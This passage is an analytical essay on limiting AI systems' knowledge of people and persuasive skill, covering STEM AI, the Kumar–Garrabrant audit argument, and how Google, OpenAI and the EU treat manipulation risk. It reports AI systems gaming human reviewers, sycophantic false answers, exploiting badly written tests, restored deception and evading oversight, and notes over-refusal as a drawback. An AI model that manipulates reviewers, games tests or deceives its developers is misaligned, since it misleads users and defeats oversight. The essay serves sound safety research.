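As an invented example, suppose the system drafts 100 plans, 30 of them good, and the reviewers approve every good one. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, 7 of the 70 bad plans happen to look good to them, so 30 of the 37 approved plans (81%) are good. If it does know about them, it makes 50 of the bad plans look good, and only 30 of the 80 approved plans (38%) are good. Approval is then much weaker evidence of quality, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant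 describe this as a loss of independent audits and compare it to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

Avoiding human models would not completely prevent flawed plans from being accepted. If engineers reject a flawed plan, adjust the system and try again, they will eventually keep a version whose flaws they don't notice, even if it knows nothing about them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only when the engineers revise the system, not every time the system searches for a plan.

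Supporters of limiting social ability also worry about mistakes in building the system. A system that predicts people well needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them. If a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's goal, one designed to solve puzzles would just fail at them, but one designed to satisfy human wishes might work against those wishes. Blackmailers could also pressure such a system by threatening to act against people's wishes. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

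The persuasion experiments partly support the argument about audits, since participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. But they also suggest a system can win approval while knowing little about its audience. OpenAI's o3 convinced people after asking them almost nothing, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A transport system that knew nothing about its reviewers might still overwhelm them with plausible figures, so keeping it ignorant might help less than it does in my invented numbers.

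### Training on technical material alone

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a training plan that limits social ability, called *STEM AI* after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer trains a model only on abstract technical problems and uses tools that examine its internal workings to check that it isn't reasoning about people. Hubinger also asks whether each proposal is competitive, including whether developers could train the system at a reasonable cost and whether it would be powerful enough to be useful.

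Narrow systems of this kind already exist. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. But GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, is a general language model, so its success doesn't show that a model could get that far on technical material alone. Technical writing also contains some social information. Good textbook writers, for example, anticipate what their readers will misunderstand.

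Garrabrant debated the plan with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in February 2021. Garrabrant thought it plausible that a developer could train a strong technical system without human models, that such a system could be enough to make the future safe, and that it would be less risky than the alternatives. He didn't think all three claims were likely to be true, but he thought the chance was large enough to deserve attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim. He thought the usual approach, in which people supervise and correct a system that may model them, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

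By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that supervisors needed a clear line they could enforce. Supervisors might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them. The finding that models use mostly different neurons for arithmetic and simple social judgments gives some support to a line between technical and social thinking, but shared attention mechanisms could blur it.

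Shah expected STEM AI to be fairly safe if it was only somewhat smarter than people, because deceiving people would require understanding them. He was more afraid of a vastly smarter version. If it had goals of its own, it might want more resources and learn about the people who control those resources before anyone could react. Garrabrant agreed that developers shouldn't rely on the approach forever.

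### Limits as a source of trust

Grace (2026), in *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, argues that being less capable can sometimes benefit the agent itself. A negotiator who cannot go above a certain price is hard to push above it. Outside negotiation, limits help other people trust an agent:

- A promise is more credible from someone who would find it hard to break.
- People can read a face because its owner can't fully control it.
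- Someone who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind, since few people could keep up an act for that long.
- An employer may prefer an accountant who couldn't hack the company's accounts.

An AI system that lies smoothly or switches easily between personas might be less desirable as a colleague. Two results from games fit this argument. Players who were easy to predict tended to do better in the games with private messages, and the agents that kept their money in AREG did so mostly by refusing the first request. But these agents may have been capable of acting differently, and an agent can earn some trust by being consistent without losing that capability.

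The benefit also depends on whether other people can verify the limit. A blush is credible because it is hard to fake, but customers can't easily check a developer's claim that its model can't lie well. Ten examples were also enough to bring back most of the deception that researchers had trained out of two models. A model's written reasoning may be its closest equivalent to a blush. When QwQ-32B gave users false answers to please them, its reasoning still contained the correct answers.

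### Objections and replies

Human oversight can teach a system about people. Garrabrant raised this point in the debate, and Shah, who hadn't fully appreciated it before, generalized it. If a program grades only the final answer to a physics problem, the feedback can contain almost no information about people. If people also grade the steps, the system learns something about what they notice and approve of. Shah guessed that this would give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the number. For a sales system, which has to learn about people anyway, he guessed an increase of 1%.

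A developer could avoid this by grading only results, but then the system might reach them through unchecked reasoning that people would find strange. The objection is serious for STEM AI but matters less for today's chatbots, which have already learned about people from pre-training.

Another objection is that a strong reasoner would work out how to manipulate people anyway. Planning an experiment and planning a deception both involve predicting what will happen and choosing actions accordingly, so a system that is good enough at one may be good at the other. The best reply is that reasoning needs information. A system can't learn what frightens or flatters people from algebra alone, so without data about people it would have to experiment on them, and its supervisors might notice. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some information about people would still leak in, since even an abstract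 puzzle contains traces of the person who designed it.

Existing experiments don't settle this. Reasoning training seems to have helped in MakeMeSay but hasn't reliably improved theory of mind. The models in those tests were trained on a great deal of text about people, so none of the results show whether a system could work out how to manipulate people from scratch. Still, I find the objection fairly convincing for a general model, because removing only its practice at persuasion would leave its knowledge of people and its ability to reason.

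Good software work may also require an understanding of people. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen et al., 2025) points out that coding agents can now plan, edit and test complex programs but still struggle to work out what a user wants, especially when the instructions are vague. Mechanize (2026), an AI company, calls poor theory of mind one of the main things keeping models from being good software engineers. Although this is an opinion rather than a measurement, it suggests that technical work will need more social understanding as models take on larger parts of a project. For example, a system designing a faster processor has to understand which trade-offs its users would accept. If it also had to get the factory built, it would need to negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits.

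Zhou and colleagues propose a design that suggests a partial reply. They pair the coding agent with a second agent that infers the user's goals and preferences from instructions and earlier conversations, remembers them, and makes suggestions to the coding agent. In principle, a developer could monitor or restrict this second agent without affecting the coding agent's technical skills. But the second agent also builds a lasting profile of the user, which could be used to manipulate them.

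Finally, limiting social ability would sacrifice some of its benefits. A teacher has to guess which false belief led a pupil to the wrong answer, a mediator has to find out what each side would accept, and someone comforting a grieving person has to notice whether the last remark helped. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge a broader drawback, which is that most worthwhile tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want, and precise instructions usually leave out something people care about. Even if a system could prove any theorem, it isn't obvious how we would use it to make the world better.

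One reply is that not every system needs every skill. A laboratory could use a technical system that knows little about people, while schools use a different one under closer supervision. The unlearning experiments didn't measure teaching or mediation, so it is hard to know how much either would suffer under a milder limit. They do show that a careless limit can have unwanted effects, since the models trained through distillation to stop deceiving also gave away surprise parties.

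Kumar and Garrabrant think that developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all. Their argument makes sense for a system that acts on its own understanding of what people want, because a partly correct understanding could be dangerous. It is less convincing for persuasion, where a model that shifts opinion by 9 points instead of 13 is probably a little safer, even if it still understands people quite well.

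### What a limit could act on

Developers can limit a model's knowledge of people, its practice at influencing them, its willingness to do so, the length and speed of its replies, or its access to people.

Limiting knowledge is the most thorough option and probably has the greatest drawbacks. The developer would have to filter the pre-training data or use a different kind of data. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. For a language model, filtering would remove much of the text that teaches it to code, and trying to remove social knowledge later could damage its general reading ability.

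Limiting *interactive skill* would mean not rewarding a model for changing people's minds, winning negotiations or bluffing. This should reduce technical ability very little. When researchers trained models to calm people down, coding scores didn't fall, so a model that skipped such training would probably code nearly as well. But it would be a worse negotiator and perhaps a worse tutor.

A limit on persuasive skill would be hard to enforce because ordinary post-training may teach persuasion by accident, as one update to GPT-4o may have done. A developer would have to run large persuasion experiments before and after each major update. Other people could also add the skill back to an open model, for example by filtering its replies.

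Willingness is much easier to change than ability. Google DeepMind measures the two separately by comparing people who talk to a model explicitly told to steer them, people who talk to a model without such instructions, and people who don't talk to a model. OpenAI tries to shape willingness through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the latest version is organised around five values, including honesty and supporting human agency. For example, a model may warn a user who is about to send an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would want on reflection as the user's decision. The model can still understand the user, but the spec limits what it should do with that understanding.

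The drawback of limiting social ability is that a cautious model may refuse legitimate requests, such as helping a student argue an unpopular side in a debate. The loss of technical ability can be small, judging by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but someone who can retrain the model may easily remove the limits.

Limiting the length and speed of replies has the most direct evidence, since it eliminated the AI's lead over elite debaters. But these limits would make a model very annoying to use. At 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, a 1,500-word explanation would take about 27 messages and 42 minutes. A developer could apply the limits only to conversations about contested issues, but users could get around them by asking for an essay. A propagandist could also hold more conversations to make up for the smaller effect of each one.

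The strictest way to limit a model's access to people is to send its output only to a program that checks proofs or runs tests. Flattery doesn't work on such a program, so the audit stays independent even if the model has learned a lot about people. A model might still exploit a badly written test, as many models did in *DECEPEVAL*. This limit would hardly restrict work in pure mathematics, but it would rule out teaching, mediation and every other use that involves conversation.

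Looser limits include checking users' identities and banning political campaigning. The evidence for them is indirect. Since the AI's effect on political views mostly faded within months, a campaign would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly. Limiting repeated contact might therefore prevent more harm than limiting a single conversation, but the persuasion experiments didn't compare the two.

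### How existing rules treat manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (Google, 2026), applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

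The table compares manipulation with the other risks. The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights from theft, and a higher number means stronger protection.

| Threshold | Recommended security level | Separate lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | No |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | No |
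| Accelerating AI research | 3 | Yes, for stealth and situational awareness |
| Automating AI research | 4 | Yes, for stealth and situational awareness |

Google says it does not recommend costlier security against manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The first reason has some support, since persuasive effects fade. The second seems more doubtful, because participants in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims.

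Google classifies manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. If a model tried to deceive its own developers, the stealth threshold, which covers the ability to get around basic oversight, would be more relevant. The framework therefore splits social ability according to whether a person or the model itself is behind the manipulation.

If a model crosses the manipulation threshold, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to the public. Its suggested safeguards include safety training, monitoring and user verification, which mostly limit the model's willingness to manipulate and people's access to the model. Google can also consider whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version of the framework an improvement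 but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation separately from other risks and includes independent external testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and its highest threshold was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". A persuasion rating above medium could therefore have blocked a release.

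OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its tracked categories because OpenAI judged that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Persuasion also isn't a current focus area in the framework's new research categories, which cover possible severe risks that OpenAI doesn't yet track fully, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with the risk itself.

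The persuasion experiments suggest that models are still far from able to convince almost anyone to act against their interests. This supports OpenAI's view that the immediate risk is lower than the old threshold implied. But it is a poor reason to stop publishing comparable scores, because only repeated tests can show whether models are getting closer to the threshold.

OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after an unreleased model breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update when it classified Astra as the first model to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

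European regulation has given OpenAI a reason to assess manipulation again. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This risk covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

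OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations, lists the same four risks. OpenAI therefore has a process for managing manipulation risks, even though its 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't track persuasion. The EU code leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. Its examples include filtering training data, training a model to refuse and restricting who can use it, which limit the model's knowledge, its willingness and access to it.
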